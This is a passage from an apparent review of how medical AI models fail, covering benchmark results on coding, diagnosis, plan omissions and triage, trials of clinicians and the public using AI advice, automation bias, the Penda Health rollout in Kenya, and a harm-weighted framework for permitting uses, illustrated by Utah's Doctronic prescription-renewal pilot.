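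MedHELM and BRIDGE give very different impressions of how well models write. A hospital choosing a note-writing tool would learn more from counting errors in its own notes than from either benchmark.

Coding, which means turning a clinical note into entries from a standard list such as the International Classification of Diseases, was the weakest task in BRIDGE. The best model scored 9.9 without examples, and the best scores with examples were around 15. Models could not search the list during the test, though a product built for coding could.

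These scores seem to understate models' knowledge of medical codes. In Warner, Grandhi and colleagues' *Medmarks* (2026), which covers 61 models, the larger open models averaged 94.5% on easy questions about the codes. Recognising a code is evidently much easier than reading a long note and producing every code that applies. The models averaged only 44% on medical calculation without a calculator, but that average includes many small models, and a hospital could give the software a calculator.

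### Tests and diagnoses

Brodeur and colleagues also used 143 recent case records from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* series that the INTERNIST-1 team used in 1982. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them and put it first in 52%. Its accuracy was not significantly lower on cases published after its training data ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

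The same model chose the right next test in 87.5% of 136 cases, and its choice was unhelpful in only 1.5%. Choosing one good test is easier than doing everything a patient needs, which may explain why Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, completed every required action in only 44.1% of simulated consultations in Fang and colleagues' study. A doctor who is stuck may want only the next step, while software that orders tests by itself has to get the whole set right.

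Six other cases came from the 105 that Berner and colleagues used to compare four diagnostic programs in 1994. These had never been public, so o1-preview could not have memorised them. Its median score for reasoning was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians with ordinary resources. With so few cases, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites the DXplain study as evidence that older expert systems still beat language models on unpublished cases, but the differences in that study could have been due to chance.

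Naming a final diagnosis may be relatively easy in part because a program can answer many examination questions of this kind just by associating words. Jia and colleagues built a program that counts how often each possible diagnosis appears near the patient's symptoms in a large collection of text, then picks the best match. It answered 46.7% of 719 five-option questions correctly. OLMo, a small language model trained on the same text, answered 44.1% correctly. The two succeeded on largely different questions, so OLMo was not simply counting, and both were far weaker than current models.

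Guo, Du and colleagues gave three models a Chinese licensing examination in prenatal ultrasound (*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, September 2026). Their results suggest that models still do worse on case-based questions than on factual ones.

| | All 125 questions | 20 case vignettes | 47 linked questions about developing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 84.0% | 60% | 89.4% |
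| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Grok-4 | 84.8% | 70% | 95.7% |
| Senior physician | 89.6% | 95% | 93.6% |
| Less experienced physician | 80.0% | 65% | 76.6% |

Guo, Du and colleagues conclude that the models have a great deal of medical knowledge but are not ready to reason about patients independently. The evidence is mixed. On the vignettes, the models did much worse than the senior physician but about as well as the less experienced one. On the linked questions, which also require reasoning as new facts arrive, they did about as well as the senior physician and better than the less experienced one. The vignette result depends on 20 questions and one outstanding physician.

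### What models leave out of a plan

The NOHARM test is based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues turned 100 of them into test cases, changing details to protect the patients, and asked each model for an assessment and a plan. Physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions for these cases by how much good or harm each would do. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action called it severe.

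In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted dangerously to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was that it would be reasonable to try again cautiously, with other drugs to dampen the reaction. The paper gives this as its example of a weaker answer.

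The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Always recommending no action would have produced a rate of 37%. The weakest system's rate was only about a third lower than that, while the best system's was more than nine-tenths lower.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that omissions made up 76.6% of all harmful errors in a group of systems that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

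Strict marking probably inflates these numbers. The automatic marker often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Many omissions involved follow-up appointments or advice to the patient, which a doctor might provide anyway. The results show what could happen if someone followed each plan exactly, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm to real patients.

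General-purpose models left out less when the prompt asked for a complete plan, but the clinical tools did slightly worse with that prompt, perhaps because their makers had already given them suitable instructions. The clinical tools still did better than the general models as a group. Lazarus reports that Doximity Ask came first and that the head of a rival company, OpenEvidence, objected that the researchers had allowed a retest. The order matters little, because the differences among the four clinical tools in the main comparison were not statistically significant.

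A second model can catch some of the omissions. Review by a model from another company improved the plans by an average of 2.6 points more than having a model review its own work. But the final reviewer had to be a strong model, and some combinations did no better than a single model.

### Judging urgency

The ChatGPT Health study used 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions. The service recognised typical emergencies such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, but overall its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and for breathing that was about to fail, it recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours.

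In some versions, relatives or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases this greatly changed the advice, usually towards less urgent care. Crisis-help messages appeared more often when suicidal patients mentioned no particular method than when they named one, which is the opposite of what one would want.

Tests in single specialties have found lower but still worrying rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers (8%), compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. With 50 answers, ChatGPT's true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. *Large language models for late-life depression* found rates for all patients of 10% for ChatGPT, 16% for Gemini and 22% for the Chinese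 model Doubao, and ChatGPT gave a complete response to only 12 of 30 crises.

Overall accuracy can be misleading. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89%, but half the vignettes described patients who needed immediate emergency care, so software that always answered "go to the emergency department" would have scored 50%.

Cortico's test includes the newest models. Each model read a summary of a patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, and could flag one dangerous condition. The 900 patients were synthetic, and 640 of them needed action beyond routine care.

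| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients, 5% of whom have something serious. Software with Claude Opus 5.5's error rates would miss about 10 of the 500 serious cases and wrongly escalate about 2,600 of the other 9,500 patients. Only 16% of its alarms would be correct. That many false alarms would be acceptable for finding heart attacks if each one led to a blood test, but they would be harder to justify if each one led to an ambulance.

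The models' performance also varied widely by condition, which the average doesn't show. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each missed 11 of 25 pancreatic cancer cases, which made up most of their misses. None of the models outside the Llama family missed a heart attack, a clot in the lungs or a severe allergic reaction. Like ChatGPT Health, the models recognised textbook emergencies but had more trouble with conditions whose early symptoms are vague.

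These results do not mean that the failure rate on emergencies has fallen from 52% to 2%. In Cortico's test, a cancer referral within two weeks and a same-day check of the airway both count as escalation. A model could therefore pass by giving the same kind of advice that counted as a failure for ChatGPT Health. The summaries also had no vital signs or examination findings, and the models could not ask questions.

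The answer key is also open to doubt. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the ranked models, wrote the assessments that Cortico used to check its rules, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the rules. Cortico also excluded cases in which the right answer was unclear. In an earlier audit, 27.0% of models' answers to such cases were unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the cases it kept. Cortico acknowledges that its test understates failures on complex patients.

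### Which weaknesses have lasted?

Omissions have persisted, appearing in GPT-5.1's ward-round records, the plans of mid-2026 models, and Claude Opus 5's simulated consultations. Better medical knowledge has not eliminated them, perhaps because people rarely ask for everything and models are trained to give answers that people like to read.

Language models are also still sensitive to wording. In the NOHARM test, physicians altered details that should have made no difference to the advice, such as an unrelated past illness. Every model did worse on the altered cases, although the clinical tools declined less than the general ones.

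Language models used to be clearly weak at choosing what to do next for a patient. On five management cases, GPT-4 had a median score of 42%, while o1-preview scored 89% and physicians with ordinary resources scored 34%. Five cases is a small sample, but Brodeur and colleagues estimated the improvement over GPT-4 at 41 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 53.

False alarms have become less common but still occur. In Cortico's test, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6 Astra missed about the same share of serious cases, but GPT-6 Astra escalated 27% of benign cases, compared with 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and older model, escalated only 7% of benign cases but missed about half of the serious ones.

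It is less clear whether people can still easily persuade models that an emergency is harmless. Cortico added a line to each case stating that the clinician's working diagnosis was a harmless condition, and found no consistent effect on seven models. This is encouraging after the ChatGPT Health results, but Cortico tried only one wording, and a doctor's tentative diagnosis differs from a relative's insistence that nothing is wrong.

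Models trained specially for medicine have caught up with general-purpose models. In BRIDGE, most medical models did worse than similar general-purpose models, partly because developers had built them from outdated ones. Warner and colleagues tested six newer medical models and found that they generally did better than their general-purpose counterparts.

For some tasks there is no good way to measure progress. PPC Land reported that GPT-5 made 14.5 severe errors per 100 cases in the first version of the NOHARM test, but the scoring has since changed, so the old and new figures can't be compared. The low scores for coding come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Current models may do much better, but a hospital that wants to use one for coding would have to test it on its own records to find out.

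## Does accurate advice make its users more accurate?

Accurate advice usually makes people more accurate, but often by much less than its quality would suggest. Users overlook or reject the software's right answers, and sometimes replace their own right answer with its wrong one. How often they do either depends on the task, the user and the way the software presents its advice.

### Doctors with Iliad, QMR and Isabel

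Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, asked 216 people at three American medical centres to diagnose nine difficult cases each, first unaided and then with Iliad or QMR. A third were senior physicians, a third residents and a third final-year medical students. Their average score for diagnostic quality rose from 5.7 to 6.1. They listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before consulting the program and 45.4% afterwards.

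That net gain is the difference between the 232 cases (12.0%) where people added the correct diagnosis after the consultation and the 117 (6.0%) where they dropped it. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

Students gained the most. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* reports that the 144 qualified doctors in the trial went from 46.4% to 50.8%. Together with the overall figures, this implies that the students went from about 26% to 35%, roughly twice the doctors' gain. Gains also differed by program, with QMR improving the quality scores about twice as much as Iliad did.

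To study when QMR's advice was useful, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, gave 108 physicians cases that varied in difficulty and in how good QMR's information was likely to be. The physicians did better on easier cases and on those for which QMR had better information, and they were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis if QMR displayed it. Irrelevant suggestions did not stop them from using the helpful ones, although this had been a worry about such programs. Every physician had QMR, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

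Tests of Isabel also found modest benefits, though advice that improves one subtask can evidently make another worse. *Early diagnostic suggestions* describes a test in which the average number of important diagnoses that 39 physicians left out fell from 5.06 to 4.61. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, users added an important diagnosis after consulting Isabel in 94 of 751 cases (12.5%). However, in 44 cases they removed important tests they had originally planned.

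### Physicians with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, taken from the unpublished set of 105 that Berner and colleagues had used to compare four diagnostic programs. The physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

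The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but the gap between its score of 92% alone and the 76% scored by physicians using it still needs explaining. Every surviving transcript shows that the physicians used the model, so they did not ignore it. The gap may be partly due to prompting, because the researchers refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own. The physicians may also have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the trial did not test these explanations. The scoring may also have contributed, because it rewarded writing out the evidence in full, which is easier for a language model than for a doctor with limited time.

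In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), clinicians who used a model called AMIE also did worse than AMIE alone. Interviews give some support to the idea that first impressions matter, as the clinicians tended to stick to the list of diagnoses they had made before consulting AMIE. Several said that their own follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions the evidence did not support.

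GPT-4 helped physicians more with deciding what to do for a patient than with diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases with or without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so the task may not be the only reason their results differ. But a hospital that had seen only the diagnostic trial would have had no reason to expect this benefit.

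### Deliberately wrong advice

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites research suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models after training in AI. But trained doctors can still be misled by the models' mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

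The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the doctors and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in half the advice |
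|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the right-hand column came with sound advice. If the doctors did as well on those as the other group did, the share of correct diagnoses on the three altered cases was:

2 × 76.1% − 90.5% = 61.7%

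That is about 29 points lower than with unchanged advice. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with none. In an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice lowered their accuracy well below what they achieved unaided.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch in which mammogram readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The most experienced readers did best, but even they were wrong more often than right.

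Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in earlier tests, and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The lights can help only if the three models detect the error. The models may be worse at detecting a language model's own mistakes than planted ones, since models often fail on the same questions.

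### Citations that make wrong answers convincing

In the deliberate-error trials, half the advice in some groups was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied advice with its natural rate of error. In that study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own answer.

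The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions.

| CORA's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
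| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right in 644 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians with CORA did better than they had alone but worse than CORA itself. Of their 128 final wrong answers, 61 were in decisions where CORA was also wrong. In the other 67, slightly more than half, the physician had seen the right answer but did not adopt it.

Citations strongly influenced which advice the physicians believed. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 77% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician rejected CORA's answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

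The numbers for wrong advice are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the citations were supportive. Physicians already inclined to believe CORA may have read its sources more generously, so the study can't prove that the citations caused the change. It does suggest that asking a doctor to check the sources is a weak safeguard if the sources appear to support a wrong answer. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that showing users the reasons for an AI's decision does not reliably reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice.

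### Students with ChatGPT

The rheumatology trial by Roemer and colleagues found a much larger benefit than the GPT-4 trial with physicians. Its 68 medical students each diagnosed three written cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those with only ordinary resources. The students with ChatGPT also did slightly better than ChatGPT alone, which scored 71.6%.

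Students had more to gain than physicians, as in the 1999 trial. The researchers also helped them use the model by supplying the first prompt, telling them to enter the complete case, and making them try again if they left anything out. This removed two of the difficulties the physicians may have had in the GPT-4 trial.

ChatGPT did badly on one of the three cases, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. It usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. Of the 34 students who had access to ChatGPT, 25 had the right diagnosis before consulting it and only 18 afterwards. The number who chose juvenile idiopathic arthritis rose from one to 13. Two students avoided the mistake by asking ChatGPT about the age limit for that diagnosis, a fact they could easily check.

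By the trial's measures, students followed ChatGPT's advice in 8 of the 29 instances where it was wrong and rejected it in 8 of the 73 where it was right. But 28 of the 29 wrong suggestions concerned this one patient, so a medical school can't use the first figure to predict how its students would handle other mistakes.

Before using ChatGPT, the students who were more confident were more often right. Afterwards, the students were more confident on average, but their confidence no longer predicted whether they were right. A supervisor who checked only the cases the students were unsure about would therefore have missed many of the errors.

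### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested a language model on real patients. Clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, see most of the patients on their own. The clinics' AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check each officer's entries in the medical record during the visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem and a yellow one for a moderate concern. For a serious concern, it shows a red pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge.

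Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri listened to a baby's heart and heard a sign of a possible defect. She credited the tool and said she would have missed the sign on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinical officers. Independent physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reduction in diagnostic errors was about one per 18 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in it.

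Penda had to work to get the officers to act on the advice. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to consult the tool, and they did so in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the checks automatic. At first this made little difference, and officers left a red warning unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits whether or not they could see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% during the coaching period.

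The lights were much more informative for some subtasks than for others. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in a step, grouped by the last light the tool had given for it.

| Step | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Choosing tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

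The diagnostic error rate was more than twice as high with a red light as with a green one, but the error rate for tests did not depend on the colour. Even with a green light, the physicians found fault with a third of the treatment plans, so an officer who took green as approval would often have been mistaken. The physicians' judgments are also uncertain, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance.

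Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients got better. Their randomised trial covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

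The recorded care did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. This improvement may not change outcomes much within two weeks if most patients recover anyway. A benefit like the one to Njeri's patient would also be hard to detect in a two-week failure rate. The researchers estimate that a trial of rare outcomes such as death or hospital admission would need more than 100,000 patients.

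The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Bad advice was a much smaller problem than the neglect of good advice. Unlike Penda's first rollout, the trial added no incentives to act on the alerts, which may partly explain the neglect.

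### Where conversations with the public broke down

Members of the public have more trouble using a model's knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written scenarios to act out as a patient at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose among five levels of urgency, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

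The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but fewer than 34.5% of the people using them did. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone judged urgency correctly 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was about the same as the control group.

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the right answers had gone.

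| Relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss happened because users didn't give the models the necessary facts. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never supplied it. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

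The rest of the loss happened after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Users put an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right, so they picked out the right suggestions hardly better than chance. Most patients cannot recognise the right condition on a list, as a doctor often can.

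These models are now old, and a newer one may ask better questions. Testers can't assume that it does, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the failures. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human users with language models, the results were better than those with real people and only weakly related to them. This is a reason to be cautious about any test in which one model plays the patient for another.

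### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. If a nurse notices that the woman with chest pain is sweating but lets her wait because the software ranks her as non-urgent, the nurse commits an error of commission by following wrong advice despite evidence against it. If the nurse doesn't look for signs of danger because the software gives no warning, that is an error of omission. The trials described here mostly measured errors of commission. Errors of omission are harder to study because there is no wrong advice to count.

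Users can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, as when the nurse dismisses a correct warning because she has already decided the woman has heartburn.

Telling people to trust software less will reduce one of these failures and probably increase the other. They need a way to tell good advice from bad, which is easier for some subtasks than for others. A nurse can check a dose against the patient's chart in seconds, but can't quickly check that a list of diagnoses is complete. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to software more as its output gets harder to verify. If so, human review is weakest where reviewers can't easily find the answer on their own.

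### How many errors do human reviewers catch?

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch a system's errors. Several studies give an idea of how many get through. The studies define a caught error in different ways, so the table counts an error as caught if the person's final answer was right.

| Reviewers | Wrong output | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish primary care doctors | False reports of atrial fibrillation or flutter | 41 of 77 (53%) |
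| Cardiologists whom those doctors consulted | The same | 9 of 9 |
| AI-trained doctors in Pakistan | Planted errors in ChatGPT-4o's recommendations | About 62% (estimated above) |
| Dermatology physicians | CORA's wrong answers | 31 of 92 (34%) |
| Medical students | ChatGPT-4o's wrong diagnoses of one patient | 12 to 18 of 28 (43–64%) |

The figure for Pakistan makes the doctors look better at catching errors than they were, because it includes some who never looked at the wrong recommendation. The students' result is a range because it is uncertain which of them received the right diagnosis from ChatGPT. Every group except the cardiologists, who saw only nine cases, let through more than a third of the errors.

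Reviewers can also spoil right answers, so the catch rate alone does not show whether a review improves accuracy. If a system's error rate is e, reviewers catch a share c of its errors, and they turn a share s of its right answers into wrong ones, then:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

CORA was wrong in 12.5% of cases. Reviewers corrected 34% of its errors but also changed 67 of its 644 correct answers (10.4%) to wrong ones, so the error rate after review was 17.4%, higher than CORA's own. If reviewers had corrected and introduced errors at the same rates, review would have improved accuracy only if CORA had been wrong more than about 24% of the time. As software gets more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that they might change to wrong ones.

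This does not justify removing the physicians. The questions came from existing test collections that CORA's underlying model may have been trained on, and a physician with a real patient can see things that nobody typed in. Physician review can also be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy, as long as it catches errors that would kill someone. A hospital has to measure whether it does.

The rate at which reviewers catch errors in one subtask is little help in estimating the rate in another. The Swedish figure comes from doctors who could see the tracing, but a doctor signing a discharge note may have no record of a fact the note omits. When a patient at home asks a chatbot whether to call an ambulance, no one reviews the answer.

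Testers who plant errors in reviewers' work should do so separately for each subtask, and should include answers known to be right to see how many the reviewers wrongly change. The planted errors should be about as rare as the system's real ones. In the trial in Pakistan, half the advice in one group was wrong, which could have made attentive doctors suspicious. A doctor whose software errs once in 50 cases may see dozens of correct answers in a row before a wrong one, and may no longer be checking carefully by then.

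## How could a failure profile decide what is permitted and how it is supervised?

A hospital or regulator could use a failure profile to estimate how much harm each use of a system would still cause after review. It could then permit only the uses that would cause less harm than the care patients would otherwise get. Under this rule, a model might draft notes with light checking but have no part in ranking emergency patients. Several published schemes also grade or license medical AI by what it does, but few specify how many failures are too many.

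### Estimating the harm

For each type of error:

expected harm = errors per 1,000 uses × share that nobody catches × weight for severity

The total for a use is the sum over its types of error. The two uses below are invented, and in both a minor error has a weight of 1 and a grave error has a weight of 100.

| Per 1,000 uses | Drafting notes | Emergency triage without supervision |
|---|---|---|
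| Errors | 50 | 20 missed emergencies |
| Share caught | 80% | None |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 20 |
| Weight | 1 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 10 | 2,000 |

Drafting notes produces more errors, but triage does 200 times as much harm. The exact weights hardly matter here, since triage does more harm as long as a missed emergency counts for more than half as much as a minor error. They matter more when two options are close, so a hospital should check whether a different set of weights would change its decision.

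Each error has its own weight, even within the same subtask. If one of the ten errors that get through in the notes is a dangerous overdose with a weight of 100 instead of 1, the total rises from 10 to 109. An interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warned that letting AI write patients' histories straight into the permanent record would cause "terrible mistakes" once it had done so for enough patients.

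The formula should use cautious figures, with the upper bound for the failure rate and a catch rate measured with planted errors. It should also include false alarms. If 5% of patients were seriously ill and each false alarm had a weight of 1, false alarms would account for 263 of the 358 points of harm per 1,000 patients at Claude Opus 5.5's error rates in Cortico's test.

### Comparing it with the care patients would otherwise get

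Suppose triage nurses in an emergency department miss 10 emergencies per 1,000 patients, while 30 in 1,000 people at home with nobody to ask wrongly stay there. Replacing the nurses with software that misses 20 per 1,000 would double the number of missed emergencies. Giving the same software to people at home would cut the number by a third, provided it worked as well from patients' own descriptions as from a nurse's. A hospital therefore has to measure its staff's errors as carefully as the software's.

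Utah officials made a comparison of this kind. The state is letting a company called Doctronic test software that renews existing prescriptions, and critics wanted the software to consult each patient's full medical record first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines what people know when they renew prescriptions now. In most states, a pharmacist who can't reach the prescriber may give an emergency refill based only on past dispensing. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue with little individual review.

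The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it. A strict requirement would shut out many of the people the software might help most, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The Office also acknowledged weaknesses in its comparison. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know them, and past records matter most in long-term illness. The memorandum compares only the information behind each decision and gives no error rates for either route, so the harm from each is still unknown.

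### Five kinds of permission

| Permission | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Unsupervised use | Even the worst likely error does little harm |
| Use with a sampled audit | The harm is acceptable without review, but the failure rate might change |
| Use with review before action | The harm is too high without review, and reviewers catch enough errors to bring it down |
| Use only with abstention above a set uncertainty | Most errors fall in cases where the system is unsure, and someone can take those cases |
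| No use | No arrangement brings the harm below that of ordinary care |

For the invented triage system, the choice might look like this.

| Arrangement | Missed emergencies per 1,000 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 10 | 1,000 |
| Software alone | 20 | 2,000 |
| Software alone, with an audit of 10% of its decisions | 20 | 2,000 |
| Software, with a nurse who checks every decision and catches 60% of the misses | 8 | 800 |
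| Software for the 700 cases it is surest of (3 misses), nurse for the other 300 (6 misses) | 9 | 900 |

The audit does not change the number of misses because it comes too late for a patient with a heart attack. It can only show that the software is getting worse. Review before action does best in this example, but a nurse must check all 1,000 patients. A hospital short of nurses might prefer abstention, which leaves 300 patients for nurses to check. If the reviewing nurse caught fewer than half of the misses, the hospital would do better with the nurse alone.

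Review can also make results worse, as it did when dermatology physicians checked CORA's answers. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in *JAMA*, rejects the common view that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care. The rule does not favor human review by default, so a hospital could drop review for a task where it does net harm, once the hospital has measured grave errors separately from trivial ones.

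### A ladder of permissions in Utah

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three steps by which Doctronic's software is meant to qualify for independence.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal afterwards |
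| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The software is allowed to renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. This defence covers only the first phase, and the dispute is over what evidence should be required to end that phase.

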